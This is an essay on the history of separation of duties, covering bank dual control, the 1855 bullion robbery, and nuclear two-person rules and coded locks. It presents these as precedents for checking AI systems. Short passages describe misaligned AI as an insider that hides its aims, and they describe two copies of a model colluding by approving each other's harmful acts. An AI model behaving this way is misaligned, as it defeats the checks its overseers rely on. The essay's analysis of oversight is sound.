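# Separation of duties and two-person rules as precedents for checking AI systems

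## What separation of duties is, and how banks came to use it, 1855–1914

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it. In a bank, one employee authorises a payment, another hands over the money, and a third records it in the books. Banks work this way because they have to give people power before they can know whether those people will abuse it. A cashier needs access to cash to do the job. References and a clean record are some evidence of a cashier's honesty, but they do not guarantee that the cashier will not steal when given the chance.

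The cashier is an insider, a person or system that an organisation has given legitimate access and that may use this access to do harm. A vault door protects the bank from burglars but not from insiders, because the bank lets them through it. AI systems that can send payments or change software are insiders in the same sense. Some of them may be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend, perhaps without showing it. Nobody can yet examine an AI system and confirm that its aims are the intended ones, so a company that uses one has roughly the same problem as a bank with its cashier.

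### Acting together, splitting the task, checking afterwards

Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, defines the core idea as an arrangement in which nobody can access an asset alone. Pedersen treats the financial industry's "segregation of duties" and the computer industry's "separation of duties" as names for the same practice. The arrangements share that core idea, but it is useful to distinguish them because they differ in who has to be present and when, and they fail in different ways.

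A two-person rule requires two authorised people at once for a given act or for access to a given place. Banks call this dual control, and armed forces later applied it to nuclear weapons. The standard example is a vault door with two combination locks and two officers who each know one combination. Banks often add split knowledge, giving each person only part of a code or key so that no one can use it alone. In 1983, for example, two guards at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow each knew part of the vault combination.

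A bank can also divide a task into stages and give them to different people, who need never meet. Suppose a manager approves a payment of $10,000. A teller, who holds the cash but cannot approve payments, pays it out on the manager's written order. A bookkeeper, who never handles cash, records the payment. At the end of the day someone else reconciles the cash, which means counting what is left and comparing it with the books. The count will be too low if the teller has pocketed an extra $1,000, and too high if the bookkeeper has recorded a false payment, because that money is still in the drawer. To steal without leaving a mismatch, two of them have to work together. Banks often strengthen the authorising stage with the four-eyes principle, a rule that a second person must approve a decision before it takes effect. A common example is a large cashier's cheque that needs two officials' signatures.

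An audit is an examination of records or conduct after the fact by someone who did not produce them. It cannot stop the act it examines, but it can expose a theft, help decide who bears the loss, and discourage further thefts, provided the records have not been falsified and somebody reads them.

All of these rely on a checker, the second person or system whose agreement or review the rule requires. Their value therefore depends mostly on the checker.

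### A simple model of a check

Suppose that an agent can do harm by a single act and that a checker has to pass the act first. Let p be the chance that the agent is disloyal. Let c be the chance that the checker is disloyal too if the agent is, in which case the two collude, meaning that they cooperate to defeat the check. Let m be the miss rate, the share of harmful acts that an honest checker fails to notice. Then

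chance of harm = p × [c + (1 − c) × m]

The term in brackets is the chance that the act gets past the checker. This happens if the checker joins in (chance c), or if the checker is honest (chance 1 − c) but misses the act (chance m). The figures below are illustrative and do not estimate any real institution.

| Case | p | c | m | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker is usually loyal and fairly alert | 1% | 1% | 20% | about 0.2% |
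| Checker is disloyal whenever the agent is | 1% | 100% | any value | 1% |
| Checker is usually loyal but notices little | 1% | 1% | 90% | about 0.9% |

Without any checker, the chance of harm would be 1%. Adding a second person would reduce this to 1% of 1%, or one in ten thousand, only if honest checkers never missed anything. If they miss 20% of problems, the risk is about twenty times higher, and some 95% of it comes from misses by honest checkers. Where collusion is rare, then, a bank gains more by improving what its checkers see than by screening them again for loyalty.

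The quantity c is the chance that the checker is disloyal *given that the agent is*, so it depends on how the two are connected. For two strangers, it may be no higher than p. For two friends recruited by the same gang, it is close to 100%, and the second person adds little or no protection, as the middle row shows. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. This can happen without a conspiracy, since two copies of one AI model might share a flaw from their training, and one would then approve what the flaw led the other to do.

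The miss rate can rise because of social shirking, which is making less effort because someone else is also responsible, or because the checker sees too little. New York companies around 1900 divided the issue of share certificates between a transfer agent, who cancelled the seller's certificate and wrote a new one for the buyer, and a registrar, who countersigned it. The registrar usually looked only at the two certificates and signed if the number of shares agreed. This check caught an agent who issued more shares than existed, but it missed forged transfers, because the numbers agreed. The registrar could therefore have a miss rate near zero for one kind of fraud and near 100% for another.

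A company could also require several signatures without ensuring that different people wrote them. In a case over a certificate dated 1885, the secretary of a New York company was also its treasurer and transfer agent. He wrote every signature the company's rules required, forging the president's and signing and countersigning in his own roles. He then gave the certificate to a business partner to raise money on.

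The formula covers only one attempt and leaves out honest acts that the checker blocks by mistake. It also holds p fixed, although the presence of a checker may deter some agents from misbehaving. It is still good enough for sorting out what went wrong in actual cases.

### The Great Gold Robbery of 1855

The earliest case that Pedersen examines in detail is a theft from a train. The South Eastern Railway carried gold from London to the port of Folkestone, and ships took it to Boulogne on its way to Paris. The gold travelled in iron safes with two locks, each needing a different key. On the night of 15 May 1855, thieves took about £12,000 worth of gold from the guard's van while the train was moving.

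It is not entirely clear how the railway divided the keys. Pedersen reports that the company's agent in London, its agent in Folkestone and the ship's captain each had a set of both keys, but also describes one key as staying in London and the other in Folkestone. On either account, nobody on the train was supposed to have a key. *The Bullion Robbery on the South–Eastern Railway* (Willmore, 2025) transcribes the trial reports that *The Times* printed in January 1857, including the testimony of Edward Agar, the professional thief who copied the keys. Agar described watching a clerk at Folkestone lock the safe with one of two keys that hung from the same label, and he took the other to be the key to the second lock. He said the clerk then put both keys in the cash till. If Agar was right, one clerk at Folkestone could open the safe alone, so the second lock made little difference there.

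Agar's partners were William Pierce, a former ticket printer for the railway, and two current employees: James Burgess, a guard, and William Tester, a clerk in the traffic superintendent's office. In 1854 a key went missing on one of the boats, and the railway sent the safes to the lockmaker Chubb for alteration. Tester handled the correspondence, which gave him access to the new keys. He brought them to a beer shop near London Bridge, where Agar asked for a room to wash his hands in and made a wax impression of one key.

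To get the other key, Agar posted himself a box of gold coins, addressed to a "Mr Archer" at Folkestone. When he went to collect it, he saw a clerk take the safe key from a cupboard in the office. He and Pierce returned another day and waited for the Boulogne boat. When both clerks went out to meet it, leaving the office unlocked, Pierce fetched the key, Agar took an impression of it at the door, and Pierce put it back. The copies did not work at first, so Agar rode in Burgess's van seven or eight times, filing the keys and trying them in the locks until they turned.

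On the night of the theft only one of the two locks was fastened, which a railway employee later said was the usual practice. Agar took out gold, replaced it with lead shot because carriers weighed the boxes at several points on the route, and resealed the boxes. At Boulogne one box was 40 pounds lighter than it had been in London, and the other two were slightly heavier. The weights in Paris matched those at Boulogne. The railway at first insisted that the robbery must have happened in France, but the weights were evidence that it had happened before the boxes were weighed at Boulogne.

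The weighing was in effect a fairly good audit. It revealed the theft and ruled out half the route, but it could not identify the thieves. That happened only after a quarrel. According to the British Transport Police, Pierce had kept money that Agar meant for Fanny Kay, the mother of Agar's child, and in the summer of 1856 she went to the governor of Newgate Prison and named the thieves. Agar, by then a convict in another case, supported her account. The prosecution warned the jury not to believe Agar unless other witnesses confirmed his evidence, and called railway staff, a landlady and others to do so. The jury convicted all three men on trial.

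Pedersen concludes that the administration around the locks failed, not the locks themselves. That seems right. Two locks protect a safe only if the keys stay with two people who would not help each other. Tester lent out one key and the Folkestone clerks left the other in an empty office, so the thieves never had to corrupt a second keyholder. The only person watching the safes on the journey was Burgess, who was one of the gang, so c was 100% for this theft.

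### Who bears the loss

Bankers in 1855 were familiar with theft by insiders but had few written rules against it, perhaps partly because keeping valuables had long been a favour to customers. *The Legal History of Safekeeping and Safe Deposit Activities* (Lord, 1985) describes how early American banks stored customers' gold and papers free or for a nominal fee. In *Foster v. Essex Bank*, which a Massachusetts court decided in 1821, a customer had left about $50,000 in gold with a bank, and the cashier and the clerk stole it together. The court noted that the bank did not require anyone to report such deposits to the directors and had no practice of examining them. The two officers best placed to check each other had colluded, and no one else was checking the deposits. The customer's executors sued, and the court had to decide whether a bank is liable for its officers' thefts and how much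 care it owes when it provides a free service.

From the middle of the century, specialised companies began to rent out private safes inside a guarded vault. Because they charged rent and made promises to their customers, their legal position was different when something went missing, as the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Safe Deposit Co. v. Pollock* showed in January 1878. Pollock rented a safe in Pittsburgh, and only he had its keys. The company had promised to keep constant watch, to keep other renters out of his safe, and to protect the contents from dishonesty among its own employees. Pollock later found that four government bonds, worth $3,000 in all, were missing from his envelope.

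Nobody had forced the vault, the safe or the lock, so someone must have used a key. The judges noted that a thief needed one key to reach the bonds during business hours, when the vault was open, and two at other times. They did not decide who had taken the bonds. It might have been an outsider, another renter or an employee, but in any case the loss was evidence that the company had not taken ordinary care. It was then up to the company to explain the loss, and the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld the verdict against it.

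The ruling applied only in Pennsylvania, but it must have worried vault companies elsewhere. An honest company could lose a case because it could not show what had happened. The first advice to the trade was to hire better people. Pedersen cites an 1889 answer in the *Banking Law Journal* under which "ordinary care" included prudence in choosing honest clerks. An 1895 article in the *Harvard Law Review* praised the strength of vaults against outside thieves but, as Pedersen notes, did not mention theft by insiders. Choosing honest clerks lowers p, but it gives the company no evidence to show a jury when a customer insists that the bonds were in the box.

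A committee of the American Bankers' Association took up that difficulty in September 1904. In its report to the Association's Trust Company Section, which Pedersen quotes at length, the committee imagined a customer who complains of a robbed box and a company that replies that only the customer ever opened it. Every employee with access to the vault testifies to the same thing, and the jury still has to choose whom to believe. The committee thought that the customer should not have to prove negligence and that the company should not have to explain the loss, but it was not sure that courts would agree. Whatever the law became, the committee urged "taking every practical means of protecting a company from such claims". It also complained that attendants often handled both keys to a box while the customer was out of sight. So boxes with two keys were already in use, but staff were defeating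 their purpose out of politeness or because customers did not bother to come along.

The committee's suggestions included these:

- The company should never keep a renter's key after it has rented out the box.
- An attendant should be in the vault whenever it is open.
- Two people should be present when the vault opens and closes. Where the door has a time lock, a clockwork device that keeps it shut until a set hour, someone besides the employee who winds it should have a part in settling the hour.
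- The renter should be present when the box goes back into its place.

The rule about opening and closing the vault is a two-person rule between employees. The other rules involve the customer, which was cleverer. A clerk might persuade a fellow clerk to join in a theft but is unlikely to persuade the owner of the bonds, so c is close to zero for that kind of theft. The customer might lie about a loss, but the attendant serves as a check on that, so neither has to trust the other. The arrangement protects the company from its own staff and honest staff from accusation, since a clerk who has no copy of the renter's key cannot have used it.

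Pedersen argues that the committee wrote these rules more out of concern about liability than to keep the property safe for its own sake, and the committee's own wording supports this. But companies feared lawsuits because bonds did disappear, so it would be inaccurate to treat liability and theft as competing explanations.

 

The 1904 report is the oldest document of its kind that Pedersen found, but someone may have written such rules earlier. The general principle is older still, and Pedersen traces it to the paired chief magistrates of the Roman Republic.

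Ten years later, a large company described shared access as its ordinary practice. The U.S. Supreme Court case *National Safe Deposit Company v. Stead* (1914) concerned a Chicago vault with 13,291 boxes, 9,702 of them rented. Each box opened only with two keys or two combinations, one held by the renter and the other by the company's agents, so opening it took what the company called the "joint act" of both. No renter could enter the vault unless the vaultkeeper was present. Pedersen infers from the matter-of-fact description that this arrangement was by then standard in the trade. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is thin, because the description is the company's own. No court tested it, since the state argued that the claim would fail even if every stated fact were true.

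The company also had a reason to stress the customer's key. An Illinois law of 1909 required safe-deposit companies to keep a box shut for at least ten days after a renter's death and to hold back enough of the contents to pay inheritance tax. The company argued that because it could not open the boxes alone, it did not possess their contents and could not be held responsible for them. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law without deciding who possessed the contents. It pointed out that the renter could not open the box alone either, since that took the company's master key. A company that carelessly let the wrong person in would be liable for the loss, even though it held only one of the two keys.

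## The two-person rule for nuclear weapons, from 1958

A bank can repay a customer whose bonds are stolen by a dishonest clerk, but nobody can undo an unauthorised nuclear explosion, so armed forces had to prevent the act itself and could leave little to an audit afterwards. They also feared an insider whom the prospect of discovery might not deter. A thieving clerk hopes to keep the money and stay out of prison, but a deranged officer who fires a weapon without orders may not care what happens next.

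Changes in the weapons made this fear more pressing in the 1950s. *Nuclear Command and Control* (Anderson, 2020) describes how the weapon officer on the Hiroshima mission decided to fit the bomb's gunpowder charge after take-off, because a crash with the charge in place might have destroyed the island they were leaving. Nobody could do this in flight on the single-seat aircraft that later carried bombs under their wings. Around the end of the decade, the United States was also deploying "sealed-pit" weapons and keeping many of them on high alert. These weapons had the nuclear material already built in, which left less for a second person to do.

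In October 1958 Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, wrote a memorandum on the risk of an accidental or unauthorised detonation. Wellerstein and Kelly (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*, describe it as a key document in the history of nuclear safety. Iklé proposed putting locks on the weapons and making wider use of sensors that would keep a warhead from firing in the wrong circumstances. A lock works even against an officer whose illness or disloyalty nobody has noticed.

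The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, summarises an October 1961 report by engineers at Sandia, the American weapons laboratory. The engineers recommended a "two-man rule" under which nobody would have access to a weapon alone, and coded controls to prevent unauthorised use. William Stevens, who finished the report, later said his own contribution was to notice that the training manuals were thorough enough to teach a disloyal technician how the weapons worked. He wanted fewer people to receive them.

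### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official handbook. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020) describes the same tension as a "usability paradox", in which an enemy must believe the weapons are ready for rapid use, yet they must not be so ready that one person or a mechanical fault could set them off.

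Some measures serve both aims, such as better training. An extra check usually serves one at the expense of the other. Suppose that a launch needs n people and that each of them independently has a chance f of failing to carry out a valid order, because of death, illness, a broken radio or disbelief. Then

chance that a valid order succeeds = (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that each person independently has a 2% chance of failing to carry out a valid launch order. The chance that everyone needed carries it out is 98% with one person, 96% with two and about 90% with five. Commanders can recover the lost reliability by setting up several pairs, any of which can launch, but each additional pair might also collude.

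Banks face a much milder version of the same trade-off, because a vault that stays shut for a morning does little damage. A nuclear force that an enemy expects to fail might invite an attack. This is one reason officers did not accept every safeguard engineers offered. According to the Stevens history that the National Security Archive obtained, the Navy insisted for many years that weapons on surface ships have a removable part, which the local commander held until the decision to fire. Stevens thought the same procedure intolerable for submarine missiles because it would have made them too slow to use.

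Accidents are easier to handle in this respect, because designers can set numerical limits and test components against them. The handbook limits the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million per credible accident. Engineers have no test of an officer's loyalty comparable to heating a switch until it fails.

### Two keys and areas no one may enter alone

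Pedersen distinguishes checks built into equipment from checks that depend on people following a procedure. The nuclear two-person rule uses both. In a missile launch centre, two officers must each insert and turn a key. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, cites the journalist Eric Schlosser on the Titan II missile, which would not launch unless both keys were turned at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The distance matters because an officer who overpowered a colleague and took the second key would still need another person to turn it.

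Bombers got a similar control. Safety specialists thought the cockpit switch made it too easy to arm a bomb, so designers added a second, separately mounted switch that another crew member had to use to confirm the intention to release the bomb.

These devices cover only the minutes before a weapon is used. For years before that, technicians load, repair and transport it, and any of them might tamper with it. The armed forces therefore designate no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. The Department of the Air Force's instruction *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022) requires clear markings at the zones' entrances inside a facility but forbids signs outside that would show strangers where the zones are.

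Under the instruction, a violation occurs when someone alone in the zone has had the *opportunity* to tamper with a weapon or an important component, even if nobody shows that they did. People may briefly lose sight of a colleague if the colleague could not have reached anything important. When three or more people are working together, one may use a lavatory inside the zone while the others keep track of where that person is. This standard is sensible because it lets people do their work but still counts lapses that cause no harm.

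The best-known case in which an extra person may have prevented a nuclear attack comes from the Soviet navy. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. Anderson recounts that its captain, Valentin Savitsky, believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Historians know the episode largely from crew members' later recollections, which differ, so they are uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing. If the usual account is right, the rule prevented an honest mistake by a captain under extreme pressure, and Arkhipov did not have to suspect him of disloyalty for it to work.

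### Coded locks and the four purposes of 1962

A two-person rule does little if both people want to fire the weapon, or if someone else takes it from them. By 1960 the United States had placed many nuclear weapons at the bases of its NATO allies. Anderson quotes an account of an inspection at airfields in Germany and Turkey, where armed aircraft stood ready with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said, when asked, that he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

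Another National Security Archive publication recounts that President Kennedy and his national security adviser halted further shipments to Europe until plans for locks were under way. The locks, which became known as permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. In The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy ordered them for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those in American hands. He issued the order on 6 June 1962, more than four months before the Cuban missile crisis began, although Anderson presents it as a response to the crisis.

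Attached to the order was a memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner listed four purposes that a lock might serve, in order of technical difficulty:

1. Protecting a weapon against an individual who is psychotic.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
4. Making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

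Wiesner believed that existing measures already gave some protection against a lone psychotic and that locks would make that protection "probably decisive". He also expected locks to deter unauthorised use by military units. Locks could not fully protect a seized weapon, because a determined group with enough time might bypass them. In that case, the weapon would have to destroy itself.

The list shows what a lock adds to a pair of guards. Two soldiers in the same unit, under the same bombardment, may come to the same conclusion about firing. In the simple model above, c could be close to 100% in this situation, which worried Wiesner more than any other except the lone psychotic. If the code is kept at a distant headquarters, someone who does not share the unit's danger or friendships must also agree before the unit can fire. The lock also works when the people holding the weapon outnumber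 its guards.

Wiesner proposed to start with equipment that already existed. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that accepted a preset number. As an interim measure, bombs that were hard to refit would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug. Troops would keep the plugs for those bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no specific device for the Davy Crockett, a very small weapon that troops might carry close to the front.

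The cheapest of his five options cost $2.9 million and covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the widest option, which cost about $23 million, covered all nuclear weapons committed to NATO, and was expected to be finished in August 1964.

Wiesner also had to reassure officers who feared that a missing code would leave them with useless weapons. He explained that any level of command could hold the code, and that in an emergency headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, making the weapons as ready as they would be without locks. This concession was probably necessary, but it made the protection depend on who had the code on a given day, because the lock could not stop a custodian who already knew it.

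#### Splitting and changing the code

Early locks took a four-digit code, which two people could hold under split knowledge by each knowing two digits. A thief who knew none of the digits would face 10,000 possibilities, but a custodian who knew two would face only 100 and could try them all fairly quickly if nothing prevented it. Designers later added a mechanism that disables the weapon after too many wrong attempts, and cryptographers found ways to split a secret without making it easier for any one holder to guess the rest.

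Changing a code needs the same care, since anyone who sets all the digits can later open the weapon alone. Anderson points out that a technician who exposes the lock to replace its power supply may also learn the code, so using the same code for every weapon would be dangerous. One solution was to give each small batch of weapons its own code. This limits the damage from one leak, but headquarters then has to deliver the right codes to the right units in wartime, and a mistake would leave some units unable to fire.

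Early permissive action links sat on the weapon's electrical circuits, where a skilled person might wire around them. Engineers later buried them deep inside the weapon. Some weapons now also have an active protection system, which automatically damages critical parts if it detects an attempt to reach them. Even so, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, describes permissive action links as a way to delay deliberate unauthorised acts, which is more modest than the popular idea that they are unbreakable.

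The manual also describes a division of duties between countries. NATO commanders authorize the allied unit that will deliver the weapon to carry out the mission, while American commanders authorize the American unit that guards the weapon to transfer and release it. The guards hand it over only after valid orders have arrived by both routes. An ally cannot decide alone to use the weapon, and the American guards have no aircraft to deliver it.

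### Submarines

Locks that depend on a message from outside work poorly on submarines, because a submerged boat may be out of contact when war starts. For decades, American missile submarines did not use them. Instead, a launch required the cooperation of much of the crew, with announcements over the boat's loudspeakers and several keys held by different people. To fire without orders, a captain would have had to persuade or deceive many people.

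An attacker may need fewer people than the official launch procedure requires. Stevens's history describes a safety review of the Polaris A-3 missile, which found that one knowledgeable crew member could cause a missile to fly, without help from the rest of the crew, by tampering with the metal shields around sensitive launch circuits. Civilian officials judged the Navy's proposed changes insufficient, and the Navy eventually had to spend millions of dollars altering equipment and procedures.

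Crews of American submarines, bombers and land-based missiles now need an authorisation code from outside the crew. British submarine officers can fire without one if they agree among themselves. Anderson describes how their boats carry the material needed to arm the weapons in safes under the officers' control, along with a letter from the prime minister about when to use them. Britain accepts some risk of collusion on board because its government worried that an enemy might destroy the national leadership and leave the submarines unable to respond.

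### What each member of a pair must be able to do

The Department of the Air Force does not count any two people as a pair. A commander must authorise them, a supervisor must verify that they qualify, and each of them must:

- hold a certificate from the personnel reliability programme;
- know the safety, security and control requirements of the task;
- be able to detect promptly an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure;
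- have completed the relevant training;
- have an assignment to perform that task.

The ability to detect a wrong act deserves the most attention because it affects the miss rate, m. A technician can loosen the wrong connection in full view of a guard who does not understand the work. Even if the guard is loyal, m may be close to 100%. The New York registrars had the same problem with forged transfers. A qualified pair must therefore escort any uncertified repair specialist who has to enter a no-lone zone, and the Air Force requires the escorts themselves to be able to recognise incorrect acts.

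Each member who sees a deviation must also take immediate steps to stop the procedure and must report the deviation to a supervisor. This matters in a hierarchy because it gives a junior airman who notices a sergeant's mistake an explicit duty to interfere.

Other rules keep the checks from depending on the same people. The guard who controls entry to a zone cannot also pair with somebody inside, since one person would then be doing both jobs. Two people with only interim reliability certificates cannot form a pair, although one of them can work with a fully certified colleague. Anyone with access to Sigma 14 information, which concerns ways to defeat the safeguards against unauthorised detonation, cannot join a pair with possible access to a weapon. This keeps the people who know most about bypassing the controls away from the weapons, following the same reasoning as Stevens's complaint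 about the manuals.

Seals extend the protection to times when nobody is watching. An earlier edition of the rules, the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), allowed only a qualified pair to install and verify seals. It also barred the people who stored and accounted for the seals from installing them. Otherwise, someone with access to the stored seals could break a seal, tamper with the component and fit a replacement.

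Under the current instruction, a combination of such measures can stand in for a second person. During maintenance at a missile launch centre, after workers have removed all the critical components, one qualified person may monitor a particular door alone. In one version, the door has two combination locks. The monitor knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also fits a wire seal with a serial number, confirms the number with an office at another site, and keeps no spare seals nearby. Opening the door secretly would require both combinations and a way to deceive the outside office.

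In 2013 the Air Force said its two-person concept was designed "to make sure" that a lone individual could not perform a wrong act. By 2020 the stated aim was to minimise and detect opportunities for such an act. The newer wording is more accurate because the rules contain so many exceptions.

### Screening and peer reporting

All these rules assume that most of the people involved are loyal and well. The armed forces try to ensure this by screening personnel for reliability. The Department of Defense handbook sets out the steps: a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of the person's file, a check of professional qualifications, and an interview in which the candidate can disclose problems. A certifying official then decides whether the person can take up nuclear duties.

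Screening lowers p, and therefore the chance that two unreliable people will share a shift. But it can detect only what is present at the time, and debt, alcohol, a divorce or a new political conviction may come later. Evaluation therefore continues throughout the assignment and relies heavily on colleagues. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*, Colonel Zannis Pappas describes monitoring by commanders, supervisors, medical staff, personnel offices and peers. The programme covered 12,000 Air Force personnel in 2012.

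Peers see more of each other than an investigator does, so their reports are valuable, but they also have reasons not to report. A friend may lose a job, and the rest of the team may have to work longer shifts. People may also hide their own depression if they expect to lose nuclear duties for admitting it. Continuous screening is therefore best used to supplement the two-person rule, because a partner in the room can stop a wrong act even when every earlier assessment has missed the problem.

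### Exceptions, slow adoption and disputed codes

The Air Force allows its personnel to depart from the two-person rule when an emergency immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. They must report it afterwards, and an exercise does not count as an emergency. The exception is hard to avoid, because if one of two technicians collapses near a fire, the other should not have to leave the weapon unattended while waiting for a replacement. But somebody who wanted to be alone with a weapon could try to create an emergency, and the report would come too late to prevent the harm. Air Force doctrine limits this danger by forbidding commanders to fire a weapon without an authentic order, even in an emergency that allows them to deviate from particular safety rules.

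Installing locks on the weapons was a slow process. Many officers resisted the locks at first, and accepted them partly because locked weapons were safer to disperse during a crisis. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no locks when the Cuban missile crisis began. In 1974, ten years after Wiesner's estimated completion date, the secretary of defense learned during a quarrel between two NATO members that many tactical weapons still lacked permissive action links. Installing the rest took about two more years. In 1981, roughly half of the American weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

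Whether crews used the locks properly is also in dispute. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros and kept it there until 1977. By his account, the checklist told crews to make sure that nobody had dialled in anything else. In 2014 the Air Force denied ever using a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. The public evidence does not settle the question. If Blair was right, the lock gave no protection, and the main safeguard was the requirement that two officers turn their keys. Commanders who cared more about being able to launch when ordered than about preventing unauthorized use would have had a motive to set the code to zeros.

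### No second key over the president

All the checks described so far apply to the people who carry out orders, not to the person who gives them. The Department of Defense instruction *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) names the president as the sole authority for the use of American nuclear weapons. Codes and keys let a crew confirm that an order is authentic, but they don't show whether the president is sane, sober or correctly informed.

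In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. His question was fair by the standards of the programme he was joining, which would examine his and his partner's mental fitness. The Air Force's difficulty was that a launch officer who reserves the right to judge the president's sanity is less certain to obey, and a crew 30 feet underground has little evidence to judge by.

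The main argument for sole authority is that the president may have little time to respond, since missiles can arrive within about half an hour. If a second signature were required, an enemy could block a response by killing or cutting off either person. The requirement would also let someone the voters had not chosen as commander-in-chief veto the decision of the person they had chosen. These arguments are strongest during an attack and much weaker when a president wants to use nuclear weapons first, because there may then be hours or days to consult. Some members of Congress have proposed requiring congressional approval for first use. The disagreement is largely about whether a rule can separate the two situations clearly enough for an officer to apply it in a few minutes.

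### What the absence of a detonation shows

There is no known case of an accidental or unauthorised nuclear detonation. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* notes this but also reports numerous accidents and close calls. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* (2015) likewise discusses both the record and the near misses. In a chapter for a volume from Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, the political scientist Andrew Bennett lists thirteen close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation.

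The record rules out a very high risk of detonation but is much weaker evidence against a moderate one. If each of the 65 years since Sandia's engineers recommended the two-man rule carried the same independent risk r, the chance of getting through all of them without a detonation would be (1 − r)⁶⁵. That chance is about 52% if r is 1%, and it falls to 5% only when r reaches about 4.5%. The United States' clean record is therefore consistent with a 1% annual risk, which most people would consider intolerable.

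Crediting the two-person rule in particular is harder still. There was no known unauthorised detonation before 1961 either, when there were fewer weapons and looser controls. Measuring the rule's effect would require knowing how often people tried to misuse a weapon and what stopped them. Governments have published no such count, and hardly anyone may ever have tried.

Some close calls were accidents that did not involve disloyalty. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs of about four megatons each. One went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. Sandia reports released by the National Security Archive attribute its failure to detonate to a single switch in the "safe" position. A second crew member with a separate switch can help keep a bomb safe during normal flight, but no pair could have intervened once the aircraft had broken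 up.

In 2007 the problem was inattention by several people in succession. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto an aircraft bound for Louisiana. Anderson lists five checks that should have caught the error. Handlers in the storage area worked from an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew did not wait for the inspection to finish and did not look through the glass portholes that would have shown whether the warheads were real. The driver called in the identification numbers to a control centre, where nobody checked them. The navigator did not look at the wing that carried the live missiles. After landing, the aircraft stood unguarded for nine hours.

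If each check independently missed one error in ten, all five would miss only one in 100,000. Anderson uses the incident to show why this calculation is misleading. Social shirking makes the checks tend to miss the same errors, and the airmen had also replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist. Nothing exploded, so the perfect record stands, but for 36 hours nobody knew that six nuclear weapons were missing. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued more generally that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. According to a statement in Stevens's history, the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

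### American rules since 2024

The Department of Defense reissued its basic rules for nuclear weapons on 17 December 2024. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior official, said in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the four standards had not changed in substance since 1960. Three still concern accidents, deliberate use without proper authority, and inadvertent arming or launch. The fourth, which used to require "adequate security", now requires measures against unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means". The department also kept the ban on people with Sigma 14 access joining a two-person team, and left existing service rules in force until the services publish replacements.

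The digital wording matters because the rule was developed for keys and doors. Two officers in a locked room can watch each other's hands but cannot see whether someone has altered the software that displays the order or interprets their commands.

Congress addressed AI separately in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists the provision as enacted. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The policy covers how the weapons function, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) reports that President Biden and President Xi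 Jinping of China agreed to a similar principle of human control when they met in Lima in November 2024.

Section 1638 is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban on particular uses of AI. It preserves human action in carrying out the president's decision but does not give anyone a vote on the decision itself. The passage on validating messages may be its most useful part for the two-person rule. Both officers in a launch centre rely on the same incoming order. If an AI system wrongly marked a false order as authentic, both could turn their keys in good faith, and a third officer reading the same screen would not help.

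## Separation of duties in computers and cryptography, 1975–2010

Two officers who read an order from the same screen depend on whoever controls the software behind it. Programmers met a version of this problem when organisations began to let many people share one computer. A clerk in a paper office has to get hold of the cash ledger to alter it, but any user of a shared computer may be able to reach any file unless the software prevents it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder noted in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that many of the most widely used commercial systems could not keep a determined user away from anything stored on them. They added that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user, in other words an insider.

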